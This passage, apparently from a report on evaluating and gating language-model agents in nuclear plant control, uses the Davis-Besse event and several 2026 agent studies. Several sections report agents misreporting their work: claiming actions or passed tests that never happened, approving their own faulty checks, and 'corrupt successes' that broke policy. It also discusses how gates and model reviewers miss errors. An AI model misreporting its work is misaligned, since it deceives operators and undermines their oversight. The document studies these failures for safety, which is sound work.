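Some critics object even to using AI to write documents. Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, in work for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, focus mainly on language models that help write licensing documents. They argue that licensing helps engineers find hazards because they have to work out and write down why a plant is safe. A model can produce a convincing document without anyone having done that work.

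Their point about skipped reasoning also applies to a crew that approves finished plans, although their criticism is not about control rooms and isn't evidence against an operator's adviser. Operators who work out a response themselves have to decide which instruments to believe, but when they only approve a plan, they can accept the model's choice without noticing that there was one.

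## Does a safe final state show that the actions were safe?

Some people would judge an agent by the plant's final state, and others would check each of its actions. They disagree most about runs that contain a mistake but still end well. Human operators have had such runs in real plants. One of the best documented took place on 9 June 1985 at Davis-Besse, a pressurised water reactor in Ohio.

### Davis-Besse

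The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the event almost second by second from plant records and interviews. At 1.35 a.m., with the reactor at 90 per cent power, one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped, and the reactor tripped automatically 30 seconds later. Valves on both main steam lines then closed when they should not have, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump. About five minutes after the first pump stopped, the plant had no main feedwater.

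An operator went to start the auxiliary feedwater by hand before the automatic system did, as he had been trained to do. The controls were five similar pairs of buttons, knee-high on a back panel, and he pressed the pair for low steam pressure instead of the pair for low water level. The system treats low steam pressure as a sign of a broken steam line and responds by isolating the steam generator, so it isolated both generators. Four seconds earlier, the system had automatically begun to line up one of the auxiliary pumps correctly, but the operator's command had priority.

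The shift supervisor corrected the selection about a minute later. The NRC team concluded that the mistake would have had no significant effect if the equipment had then worked as designed. But the two isolation valves did not reopen, and both auxiliary pumps had shut down because their turbines ran too fast. Staff ran to locked rooms deep in the plant to open the valves and restart the pumps. The assistant shift supervisor also readied an electric pump that the plant had taken out of use. This took him about 4 minutes, but colleagues who had walked through the same job needed 15 to 20.

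The plant had no feedwater for nearly 12 minutes. Both steam generators essentially boiled dry, and the coolant reached about 311°C, roughly 23°C above its normal temperature after a trip. By 2 a.m. the plant was stable, with no abnormal release of radioactivity and no major damage.

An evaluator who looked only at the final state would pass this run. But pressing the same two buttons would have done almost no harm if the valves had reopened, and could have contributed to core damage if the electric pump had also failed. The final state therefore depended on the reliability of the valves, the pumps and the operator's colleagues as well as on his choice. An evaluator who scored the plant's condition throughout would fail the run, because the reactor lost its heat sink, but that score would not separate the operator's mistake from the equipment failures.

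The crew made two other questionable decisions that did not show in the final state. Both steam generators were dry about two and a half minutes before any water returned. The procedure required feed and bleed at that point, but the shift supervisor did not start it. He expected the auxiliary pumps back at any moment, and feed and bleed, which he later called "a pretty drastic step", would have released radioactive coolant inside the containment building and shut the plant for days of cleaning.

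The NRC team counted this as an operator error, but it also found that the crew could not tell whether the condition had been met. The procedure defined a dry steam generator partly by a level below 8 inches, and the control-room gauge ran from 0 to 250. The computer display that could have shown the trend was out of service. An evaluator who compares the crew's actions with the true state of the plant would record a missed action, but one who compares them with the crew's readings might not. Researchers who test language-model agents in simulators face the same choice, and to make it they need to record both the true state and the readings the agent had.

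The other decision came after a relief valve on the reactor's coolant system opened for the third time that night and failed to close. The control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Plants had fitted acoustic sensors to detect flow through the valve after a stuck relief valve contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. At Davis-Besse, the sensor display was about two metres from the operator's station, and he did not look at it. He closed a second valve in the same line as a precaution, then reopened it about two minutes later, again without checking the sensor. The relief valve had closed by itself by then, but if it had still been open, reopening the second valve would have restarted the loss of coolant.

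The safe outcome did not satisfy the NRC. Its *Issue 122* set out short-term questions from the event, beginning with whether the plant could reliably remove decay heat, and its *Issue 125* covered longer-term ones. The plant owner's *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* similarly concluded that poor design and equipment failures multiplied the effect of pressing the wrong buttons.

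### Three runs with the same ending

Suppose that an agent handles a simulated loss of feedwater three times. Each time, it must take five actions: trip the reactor, confirm the trip, start the auxiliary pumps, confirm that the steam-generator levels are rising, and reduce the flow once the levels have recovered.

In the compliant run, the agent does all five. In the reversed run, it also isolates both steam generators by mistake and reopens the valves a minute later. In the unchecked run, it sees that the pumps are running and moves on without checking the levels. The valves and pumps work in all three, so every run ends with the reactor shut down and the steam generators full.

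| How the evaluator scores the run | Compliant | Reversed | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shut down and levels normal at the end | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plant within its limits throughout | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Required actions completed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Forbidden actions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall result by action | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A checklist of required actions would also miss the mistake in the reversed run, because the agent eventually did everything on the list. The evaluator has to look for errors of commission as well as omission.

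Final-state scoring will in principle reveal a dangerous habit if the agent faces enough upsets, but this can take a very large number of runs. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates the steam generators in 1 upset out of 10, and the valves fail to reopen 1 time in 100. In 1,000 runs, a reviewer who reads the actions would find about 100 wrong selections, while a reviewer who checks only the final states would find about one bad result from those selections and might blame the valve.

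Evaluators can speed this up by making the valves fail on purpose. They could also rerun the unchecked case with the pumps running but no water reaching the steam generators, as in the NRC's 2016 crew study, and see whether the agent notices. These tests would make a final-state score much more informative. But evaluators must suspect a weakness before they can choose a fault that exposes it, and the easiest way to find out what an agent neglects is to read what it did in ordinary runs.

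The action score also depends on knowing what outcomes actions can lead to. Isolating both steam generators is a serious error, unlike checking the levels an unnecessary second time, because of what it could do to the plant. Engineers learn about these effects from simulations and accidents.

### A trip and restart on the training simulator

Cha and three colleagues at KAERI ran one of the largest experiments so far on language-model agents following a reactor procedure. The task was a planned one. On the IAEA's teaching simulator, the agent had to trip the reactor by hand, confirm the trip, and bring the plant back to full power. The procedure has 26 steps and 66 separate actions:

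| Steps | Phase | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Trip the reactor and confirm it | 18 |
| 6–13 | Stabilise the plant and reset the trip | 10 |
| 14–17 | Withdraw control rods and restart the chain reaction | 11 |
| 18–26 | Raise power and connect the turbine | 27 |

The team compared two designs, both using the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, a single agent looked up the procedure, planned the actions and issued the commands in one long conversation. The second divided the work among three agents. A Planner looked up the procedure and drafted a plan, a Leader approved the plan or sent it back with comments, and an Executor carried out the approved plan. In both designs, software checked each command against fixed safety limits before it reached the simulator.

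Each design made 100 attempts, with these average results:

| | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 66.12% | 78.46% |
| Time per run | 228 seconds | 220 seconds |
| Cost per run | $0.21 | $0.33 |
| Procedure lookups per run | 61 | 12 |

Cha defines the completion rate as the percentage of attempts that completed the scenario, and the Cha slides label it a success rate. The published rates cannot be success rates, because 100 pass-or-fail attempts would give a whole-number percentage and some of the rates are not whole numbers. They are probably averages of how much of the task each run completed.

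The decimals in the reported percentages suggest that the team counted steps. One hundred runs of 26 steps make 2,600 steps, of which 1,719 would be 66.12 per cent and 2,040 would be 78.46 per cent. Counting the 66 actions instead would make a total of 6,600, and no whole number out of 6,600 gives 78.46 per cent. The match with steps could still be a coincidence, though the probability of both figures fitting by chance is about 1 in 15.

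If this reading is right, the single agent completed about 17 of the 26 steps in an average run and the three agents about 20. The number of runs that reached full power is unknown, and with three agents it could be anything from 0 to 78. Cha reports that the errors were concentrated in steps 14 to 26. If every run got through the first 13 steps, at most 32 runs with the single agent and at most 56 with the three agents could have finished. Either design would then be considerably less dependable than it looks from the headline figures.

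GPT-4o was old when the team published in May 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The reasons for failure are more useful. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*, a 2026 paper on the same experiment, examines the records of the runs and names three kinds of error:

- **Context overwriting:** a limit or instruction that the agent looked up earlier loses its effect as the conversation grows, and the agent goes on as if it had never read it.
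- **Verification omission:** the agent continues without making a check that it should have made.
- **Rejection deadlock:** the Leader keeps rejecting plans, the Planner does not produce an acceptable one within the permitted number of attempts, and the run stalls.

Cha attributes most of the single agent's failures to context overwriting. That agent looked up the procedure about 61 times per run, nearly once per action, yet still failed to respect limits it had read many steps earlier. The three agents shared what the Planner had found and needed far fewer lookups. However, a substantial part of their remaining failures came from rejection deadlock, which cannot happen to a single agent because no other agent can reject its plans.

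A completion score is a poor measure of how much these errors matter for safety. A deadlock lowers the score, although a reactor waiting partway through a planned restart may be safe. In a loss of feedwater, the same delay could be dangerous. An agent that omitted a check but happened to reach full power may still get full marks. The completion rate also gives every step the same weight, but the errors came mainly in the steps where the agent withdraws rods and dilutes the boron. Both actions increase the reactor's power, so forgetting a limit there could matter far more than forgetting one while reading gauges after the trip.

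The Leader's rejections stopped some wrong proposals before they reached the simulator, and the team suggests that this explains the higher completion rate. But Cha does not report how many dangerous proposals either design made, or how many the Leader missed. The extra 12 percentage points show that three agents got further through the procedure. Determining whether they also acted more safely would require a count of errors for each design.

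### Successes that broke the rules

*Beyond Task Completion*, by three researchers at the travel-technology company Amadeus, measures how common corrupt successes are, meaning runs that a benchmark marked as successful despite such errors. Their benchmark was τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and an online shop and has to leave the company's records in the correct final state.

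The team multiplied the benchmark's result, 1 for success or 0 for failure, by six further scores that were also 1 or 0, so a single 0 turned a success into a failure. Four of the scores cover integrity: whether the agent followed company policy, stated that policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately. The other two cover whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

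| Model and setting | Successes by final state | Successes with no violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral's model beat Kimi in the shop when only the final state counted, but clearly lost under the stricter score, which also counted violations. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58 per cent of the shop's tasks, but did so without any violation on only 24 per cent.

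GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. Because this could have biased the results, the researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting and confirmed about 94 per cent of them. The judge therefore seldom raised a false alarm in that setting, but the check did not measure how many violations it missed, so the true shares could be higher.

These percentages should not be applied directly to a control room. Many of the violations were statements to customers, such as citing a refund rule that did not exist. A wrong statement does not change the company's records, so a score based on those records could not detect it. Actions that broke policy made up between 24 and 35 per cent of the violations in the airline cases, depending on the model. An agent working alone on a reactor has no customer to mislead, but an agent that advises an operator could mislead the operator.

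GPT-5 repeatedly told customers that it would carry out a request they had confirmed, then never issued the command. This fault would matter whether an agent recommends actions or takes them. KAERI's early agent similarly reported changes that it had not made.

The study also found faults in the benchmark. Some tasks did not allow for a legitimate alternative, so an agent could lose marks for a reasonable choice. Supporters of final-state scoring make the same complaint about prescribed sequences. In other cases, the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act, and the run accidentally counted as a success.

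Skipped and faulty checks are closer to a reactor operator's work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) examined agents that had to investigate and diagnose a problem, and recorded how often they approved their own faulty work. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. The figures were 83 and 43 per cent for Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Bad checks were much more common in failed runs, so the final result is some evidence of how good the checks were. But with Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, close to half of the successful runs also contained a bad check.

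*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which software-development agents recorded a test as passed although their log contains no completed test. A score based on whether the final program works would not reveal this. The paper's remedy is to accept such a claim only if it comes with a record of the test. In a control room, an agent reporting "flow confirmed" would have to cite the instrument, the reading and the time.

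### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

The best evidence for the other side comes from aviation. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on emergencies in two light aircraft, a single-engined Cessna and a twin-engined Piper. A human pilot is assumed to fly the aircraft while the model works the switches, fuel controls and other systems. The 73 tasks include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not extend. Each model attempted each task three times, making 2,628 runs.

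This task is much closer to a plant upset than customer service is, because the model has to read instruments, work out what has failed, and follow a procedure written for one type of aircraft. However, it did not have the procedure's text and had to rely on its training. A reactor agent would normally be given the procedure, so it might miss steps less often.

Yuan and colleagues score both the final state and the actions that led to it. Every task has a list of goals for the final state, some of which they mark as critical, such as getting the engine running again. The tasks also include a total of 259 safety rules taken from the aircraft's handbooks. One rule forbids opening the cabin vents before an electrical fire is out. The software lets the model break a rule but records the violation, and keeps it on record even if the model later corrects the mistake. The model may use any sequence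 of actions that meets the goals and obeys the rules.

A run succeeds only if it meets every goal and breaks no rule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its runs. Across all 12 models, 1,024 runs succeeded and 1,604 failed:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Met every goal and broke no safety rule | 1,024 |
| Met every goal but broke a safety rule | 20 |
| Met the critical goals but missed others | 1,068 |
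| Missed at least one critical goal | 516 |

Only 20 of the 1,044 cockpit runs that met every goal broke a safety rule, or about 2 per cent, whereas the lowest share of corrupt successes in the customer-service study was 27 per cent. Of the 296 cockpit runs that broke a rule, 276 also missed a goal, so checking the final state would have caught most of the unsafe runs.

In one failed run, both the model's actions and the final state were unsafe. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to handle an electrical fire in the Cessna. The handbook's first step is to switch off the standby battery, but the model decided that the battery should probably stay on. In the simulation, the fire cannot go out until the battery is off, so the warning stayed lit. The model checked the warning five more times, decided that it might just need resetting, opened the vents, restored the electrical power, and ended the run with the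 fire still burning.

The goals in this benchmark include much of the procedure, because they specify the final position of the controls as well as the condition of the aircraft. The simulation also produces some conditions only if the model has taken the necessary steps, so the final state is hard to reach carelessly. A customer-service agent, by contrast, can leave the right booking in the database almost regardless of what it told the customer.

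The models met all the critical goals in 2,112 runs, but fewer than half of these were full successes. An evaluator who checked only whether the engine was running or the fire was out would also have accepted the other 1,088, in which the models missed something or broke a rule. Many of the missed items may have been minor, such as leaving the cabin heat off. But based on the published totals, the models could have broken a safety rule in up to 296 of the 2,112 runs, or 14 per cent.

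Yuan and colleagues also needed the records of actions to explain the failures. They read all 557 failed runs from four of the models. In 54 per cent, the model behaved inconsistently, usually by omitting, without explanation, a step it had taken in another run of the same scenario. In 39 per cent, it gave a reason for departing from the handbook. Some of these reasons recurred across models. Three of the four closed a cooling flap on a burning engine to starve the fire of air, although the Piper's handbook says to open it. The final state shows that the flap was in the wrong position, but not why. A designer needs to know the reason to choose a remedy. Supplying the right page of the handbook can correct a mistaken general rule, but a model that omits a step only in some runs needs a different fix.

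### How strict the outcome has to be

The cockpit results support final-state scoring only when the final state includes nearly everything the procedure was meant to achieve. Final power, the only plant quantity scored in the rod experiment by Lee, Roy and colleagues, is a much looser test. Checking only that the reactor is shut down and water is flowing is also much looser.

A nuclear evaluator could write a stricter checklist for the final state after a loss of feedwater, covering every valve, pump, water level and temperature. This would catch an agent that restored cooling but left a relief valve open or an alarm blocked, but it might also fail a good recovery. At Davis-Besse, staff controlled an auxiliary pump by hand for two hours. A checklist that required control-room command of the pump would have failed the plant during that time, and the evaluator would need to decide whether the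 crew or the pump was at fault.

A reactor's final state also shows less about earlier actions than a cockpit's does. A cockpit switch left in the wrong position is still there when the run ends, but a reactor's water levels and temperatures return to normal. At Davis-Besse, the steam generators went from dry to overfilled within minutes after feedwater returned. Tracking the plant's state throughout the run recovers some of this history. It would reveal an action the agent later reversed if a reading passed a limit before the reversal, but would miss one the agent reversed sooner.

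A final state, however detailed, cannot show that the model skipped a check, because reading an instrument changes nothing in the plant. The safety rules in AeroCopilotBench cannot detect a skipped check either. They forbid certain settings or require a condition to be in place early in the run, but none requires the model to read a gauge. The unchecked feedwater run would therefore pass even this benchmark, and the count of 20 unsafe successes does not capture any check that a model skipped without consequences.

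Evaluators could use a strict final-state score as a first filter. In the cockpit study, the list of goals alone would have rejected 1,584 of the 1,604 failed runs without anyone reviewing the actions. Evaluators would then need to check the 1,044 runs that passed this filter against the safety rules, which 20 of them broke, and against a list of required readings, which someone who knows the procedure would have to write.

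## Can a check before each action stop the dangerous ones?

Scoring finds an agent's mistakes after a run. A gate can stop a mistake before it reaches the plant, but only if it tests for that kind of mistake. A loss of feedwater offers an example of each kind:

| Error | Feedwater example | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Value out of range | Set the feedwater valve to 1.5 | Fixed limits on each value |
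| Permitted action at the wrong step | Cut auxiliary feedwater before the steam-generator levels have recovered | Fixed rules on the current step and plant conditions |
| Correct step in the wrong procedure, after a misdiagnosis | Mistake the upset for a broken steam line and isolate both steam generators | An independent diagnosis, or a simulation that includes the true fault |
| Action based on a faulty sensor | End the procedure because the last pump shows full flow | Comparison with other instruments |
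| Actions harmful only in combination | Open steam valves and also raise the flow of cold feedwater, so that the reactor cools too fast | Rules that cover several actions, or a simulation of the whole sequence |
| Required action never proposed | Never start feed and bleed | A deadline, enforced outside the gate |

### Matching checks to errors

Impossible values are the easy case. A fixed limit rejects a valve setting of 1.5 every time, whatever led the agent to propose it.

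An action at the wrong step is harder to catch because the same action may be correct ten minutes later. Operators cut auxiliary feedwater once the levels recover, so a gate with only a list of permitted actions would let an agent cut it too early. The gate also needs to check the current step and whether plant conditions justify the action.

Engineers can write these conditions as fixed rules, but a faulty rule can block a step that the plant needs. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) examined a gate that tracked which steps of a task were due. In some runs, the gate caused an omission by blocking a step that was due. The causes included a cancelled step that still counted as a prerequisite, and a prerequisite that the software could never record as complete. No such omission occurred in the runs that passed a separate validator, so engineers can probably find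 many of these faults by checking the rules before use.

Limits and step rules don't stop an action based on a misdiagnosis. If the agent mistakes the upset for a broken steam line, isolating the steam generators is a correct step in the procedure it has chosen, and the equipment and values are valid. But the action cuts off cooling that the reactor needs.

One of Alhazmi's simulated runs failed in this way. Claude Sonnet 5, set to low reasoning effort, misdiagnosed a change in feed composition as a sticking valve. It adjusted the controls repeatedly, and every adjustment passed the checks, but the level in one vessel rose until the plant shut down. At high effort, the same model diagnosed the same disturbance correctly and kept the plant running. A single pair of runs can't establish how much the extra reasoning helps, but the failed run shows that an agent can fail to keep a plant running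 even when every action it takes is permitted.

The checks in that experiment included a six-hour simulation of proposed changes, but the simulated plant did not contain the disturbance. *OperAItor* compares several kinds of check on 20 fault scenarios, and its simulation was an exact copy of the plant, including the fault. In one scenario, a drum was leaking, and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level. This drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped at about minute 23, instead of about minute 46 with no agent. When the software simulated each proposal first, it chose actions that kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. This worked because the simulation already contained the right fault, which an agent that has misdiagnosed the problem would not have.

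A rule tied to a critical safety function does not depend on what caused the upset. For example, a gate could immediately block any action that isolates the last available steam generator unless the reactor has another way to lose heat. Engineers might need an exception for a break that affects every steam generator.

A check that relies on the same faulty sensor as the agent will miss the error, so the check has to compare instruments. In the NRC's feedwater scenario, comparing instruments would have exposed the false flow reading, but only after the steam-generator levels had fallen noticeably. Simulator results can make this problem look easier than it is. *OperAItor* includes a fault in which a pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, but its simulation check starts from the plant's true state, which isn't available in a real control room.

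Some actions cause harm only in combination. In another *OperAItor* scenario, a hydrogen vent lost most of its capacity, and the agent responded by repeatedly cutting the feed rate and changing the pressure target. The plant stopped almost four hours into the run, after the vent had recovered, because the changes had drained a drum elsewhere in the process. The same thing happened when a language model reviewed each proposal. The plant kept running with the simulation check, which simulated the next 30 minutes.

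Rules that cover the history of a run can also catch dangerous combinations of actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses rules such as "a destructive action needs an approval earlier in the record". Engineers can tie the approval to a particular object and a window of time, which they can't do by checking each command separately. A reactor rule might forbid another increase in feedwater until the coolant temperature has settled after the last one. But someone has to think of the combination before writing the rule, whereas a simulation can reveal one that nobody expected.

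### Required actions that the agent never proposes

A gate can only accept or reject actions the agent proposes, so making it stricter doesn't help when the agent fails to propose a necessary one. If the agent never proposes feed and bleed, for example, the gate's log can show no violations while the steam generators boil dry.

Omissions may also be more common than forbidden actions. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, 2026) studied programming tasks in which the agent's code worked as requested. With the model GLM-5.3, 57 per cent of these runs lacked a required safety measure, while 30 per cent contained a forbidden action. In one run with another model, the agent added a "remember me" option to a website but never made the server reject expired logins. The proportions may differ for reactor operation.

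The remedy is a monitor that runs whether or not the agent proposes anything. For each required action, the monitor needs a condition c that makes the action necessary, a deadline d, and evidence e that the action has worked. The rule is then:

if c becomes true at time t, then e must be true by t + d

For feed and bleed, c would be a water level below 50% on the wide-range gauge in two steam generators. The evidence e would be open relief valves and measured flow from the safety pumps, not the agent's report that it had started the pumps.

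In the NRC study, a late trip would have cut the deadline for feed and bleed from 45 minutes to 13. The monitor should therefore calculate the remaining time from the state of the plant, rather than assume a fixed number of minutes after the trip, and warn the crew well before it runs out.

The condition also needs to rely on more than one instrument. A monitor that also started its timer when levels fell would have worked despite the false flow reading.

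Designers in other fields have built checks for missing steps. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes software for in-car assistants that works out the state that the proposed actions would produce, then lists any further actions the policy requires. *StateGate* (2026) blocks an agent's conclusion until there is an evidence file for each step of the diagnosis, and the agent's own statement that it has done the work does not count. A reactor monitor could similarly keep an upset open until the plant data confirm every required step on the path that applied.

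Another approach is to require the agent to propose doing nothing explicitly. *OperAItor* includes "no action" among the agent's commands, and its simulation tests that choice alongside the others. If a reactor agent had to choose a command at fixed intervals, a gate could reject "no action" when the plant needed intervention. The agent might still miss an interval, so the timer would have to run separately from the agent.

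Language models are poor at finding omissions. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models the full records of 120 runs in which required actions were missing. The best model found 49 per cent of the missing actions, and the best of the three built to guard agents found less than 6 per cent. A model that the team trained for the task found 58 per cent. Five of the stronger models found an average of 43 per cent when the run had at most four actions after the earliest requirement arose, but 25 per cent when it had more than sixteen. They would probably miss more omissions in a long upset than in a short one.

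### A gate over 66 actions

Small error rates add up over a long procedure. The trip-and-restart task that Cha tested has 66 actions. Suppose that the agent gets each action wrong with probability 1 per cent, and that the gate catches 90 per cent of its errors. An action is then wrong and uncaught with probability 0.1 per cent. If errors and catches are independent from one action to the next, the chance that a run contains at least one uncaught error is

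1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.10)^66 = 1 − 0.999^66 ≈ 6.4%

The result depends heavily on how many errors the gate catches:

| Share of errors caught | Runs with at least one uncaught error |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The gate would have to catch about 99.85 per cent of errors to bring the figure down to one run in a thousand, or designers could reduce the agent's error rate. The 1 per cent error rate in this example is the upper end of the typical range Boring gives for skilled human actions.

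The gate also makes mistakes of its own. If it wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct actions, the chance of at least one interruption is

1 − 0.98^66 ≈ 74%

or about three runs in four. An average run would have about 1.3 false rejections but only 0.6 correct ones, so about two rejections in three would be wrong. Engineers would be under pressure to loosen such a gate, and people who had to review its rejections might start waving them through.

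Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misdiagnoses the upset may get dozens of actions wrong in that run, but none in a run where its diagnosis is right. For the same average error rate, fewer runs would then contain errors, but those runs would contain far more of them. The gate's misses would also cluster, because a gate that cannot detect the misdiagnosis may accept every action that follows from it.

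The 90 per cent catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. A gate that catches every impossible value and every action at the wrong step, but nothing else, catches 90 per cent of errors if nine in ten are of those kinds. If a misleading gauge changes the mix so that half the errors come from misdiagnosis, the same gate catches only 50 per cent, and 28 per cent of runs contain an uncaught error. A catch rate measured on routine tasks could therefore be much higher than the rate during an upset.

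### When waiting is dangerous

When a check rejects an action, the upset continues. During a loss of feedwater, the steam generators keep boiling dry while the agent revises its plan. A check that wrongly rejected feed and bleed could do as much harm as an agent that never proposed it.

The checks take time even when they accept a proposal. In one set of *OperAItor* trials with OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, an average decision took 8 seconds without a check, 28 seconds with fixed checks and 118 seconds with simulation. In the NRC scenario, a simulation check of an early manual trip would have finished after the automatic trip. These delays didn't affect the published results because the software paused the simulated plant while the agent and the checks ran.

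Retries add more delay. In an earlier set of trials with the same model, the simulation check accepted the first proposal in only 3 per cent of decisions. This strict check normally required a full recovery, but could accept a partial one after the permitted attempts. With other checks in *OperAItor*, the system took no new action when the attempts ran out. Cha's three-agent system also sometimes stalled when its attempts ran out.

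A limit on attempts at least keeps an agent from retrying forever. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose an agent that stops after a fixed number of rejections and names the check that failed. In a small pilot with ten research questions, the versions without checks answered none, and every run continued until it reached a limit on steps or text. A version with checks answered eight and declined the other two. Declining to answer a research question is safe, but if an agent declines to act during a plant upset, the reactor still needs cooling.

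The right fallback therefore depends on the plant's condition. A sensible order would be:

1. If the plant is stable and there is time to spare, leave it alone and allow a limited number of revisions.
2. Otherwise, trip the reactor if it is still running. No gate should be able to block this.
3. Start the automatic equipment that can remove decay heat.
4. Alert the crew, with the rejected proposal, the reason and the time remaining.

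The alert must come early enough for the crew to act. The slowest crew in the NRC study began feed and bleed 17 minutes after the trip. If the limit for starting it is 45 minutes, an agent in charge would have to hand over by about minute 28, or sooner if the crew had not been following the upset. If the limit is 13 minutes, even an immediate handover would be too late for a crew that slow. The agent also could not hand over to a safety system, as in the design by Vyas and colleagues, because the protection system does not start feed and bleed.

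Sometimes no revision can succeed. In four *OperAItor* scenarios, the plant had lost most of its condenser cooling, and none of the single actions the team evaluated kept it within limits. The correct response was to call for help, and further attempts would only have used up time.

### Language models as checkers

Fixed rules can't cover every danger, so some designs, including the safety gate of Kim and colleagues, add a language model to review the agent's plan. *OperAItor* offers the most direct comparison of the two approaches. Its fixed checks test whether the agent has the authority to act, cites real plant data and has followed the required procedure steps. Its language-model reviewer is the same model that made the proposal. The figures below are plant stops in 20 scenarios:

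| Model proposing actions | No check | Language-model reviewer | Fixed checks | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions when new events occurred | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 | 12 |

Results were slightly worse with the reviewer in two rows of the table and slightly better in one. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. All four models are small, and a stronger reviewer might do better. But these results give little reason to rely on a model's review of its own proposals.

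Using several reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models together were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, whereas with independent errors this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. Using models from different providers may not help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between providers as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models even shared errors with another kind of AI judge, and the problem persisted with the providers' more capable versions.

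A language model's verdict on the same step can also vary, so an agent that resubmits a dangerous step may eventually get it approved. Recording the first rejection and refusing identical proposals until the plant's state changes would limit this, but a slightly reworded plan could still get through.

A reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on the information it receives. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), language models judged answers with or without the source document. Their balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was at most 0.587 without the document and at least 0.775 with it. A reviewer checking a reactor agent's actions should therefore receive the procedure and the instrument readings, not just the agent's summary of them.

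*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise for themselves when to stop, using 263 pairs of office and service tasks. Each pair had one task that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should decline or query. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent. Some agents objected only after they had acted. For example, they cancelled a flight and then found that they could not book a replacement. The reactor equivalent would be to stop a working pump before confirming that the spare will start. Newer models may do better, but in this test the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks.

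Agents also overlook evidence that they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs annotated by a language model. Half of the original errors occurred in the first 18 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it.

Perhaps the best argument for a language-model checker is that a separate model that reads the whole record might detect that full flow is inconsistent with falling levels, even if nobody had written a rule for that pair of instruments. Letting such a model raise an alarm or request another reading would be safer than letting it approve a dangerous action by itself.

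In simulated control rooms, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the same safeguards could help one model and make another less safe. An owner who replaces the agent's model would therefore need to test the agent and its safeguards together again, unless the safety argument relies only on checks that work the same way for any agent.

### What partial checks are worth

Supporters of gates can accept most of these criticisms, because a gate does not have to catch every error to be useful. In the 66-action example, it reduces the share of runs with an uncaught error from 48 per cent to 6 per cent. A correct limit on valve settings also prevents a whole class of errors, however badly the agent reasons. Engineers can verify such a rule, unlike a language model's judgement.

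Fixed checks also often need little computation. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections without any extra calls to a model. Afoud and Wu point out that a fixed check's results are repeatable but not necessarily correct, because the check accepts any error that its rule does not describe. When the *OperAItor* team had a test agent submit deliberately inadmissible proposals in 20 cases, the checks blocked 12.

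The most impressive result for fixed checks was the fall from 13 plant stops to 7 with Llama 3.2 3B, but blocking may also explain less of this improvement than it seems to. In four of the scenarios, a pump had failed and the unchecked model did nothing. With the checks, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Blocking alone cannot make a model start a pump, so the improvement probably came from the structured record that the model had to complete, or from the feedback on its earlier attempts. A good form may prevent some omissions, as a paper checklist can for a human operator.

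Fixed rules can catch impossible values, and they can catch unsafe actions when engineers can state in advance the conditions for taking them. They can also handle many sensor faults if instruments are cross-checked, and many omissions if separate deadlines are set. They are weakest against a misdiagnosis that leads to plausible steps, and a second language model used as a check may make the same mistake as the agent. The system could leave the operators to judge the diagnosis, but only if they have enough time and information to notice that it is wrong.

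## Do operators catch wrong advice?

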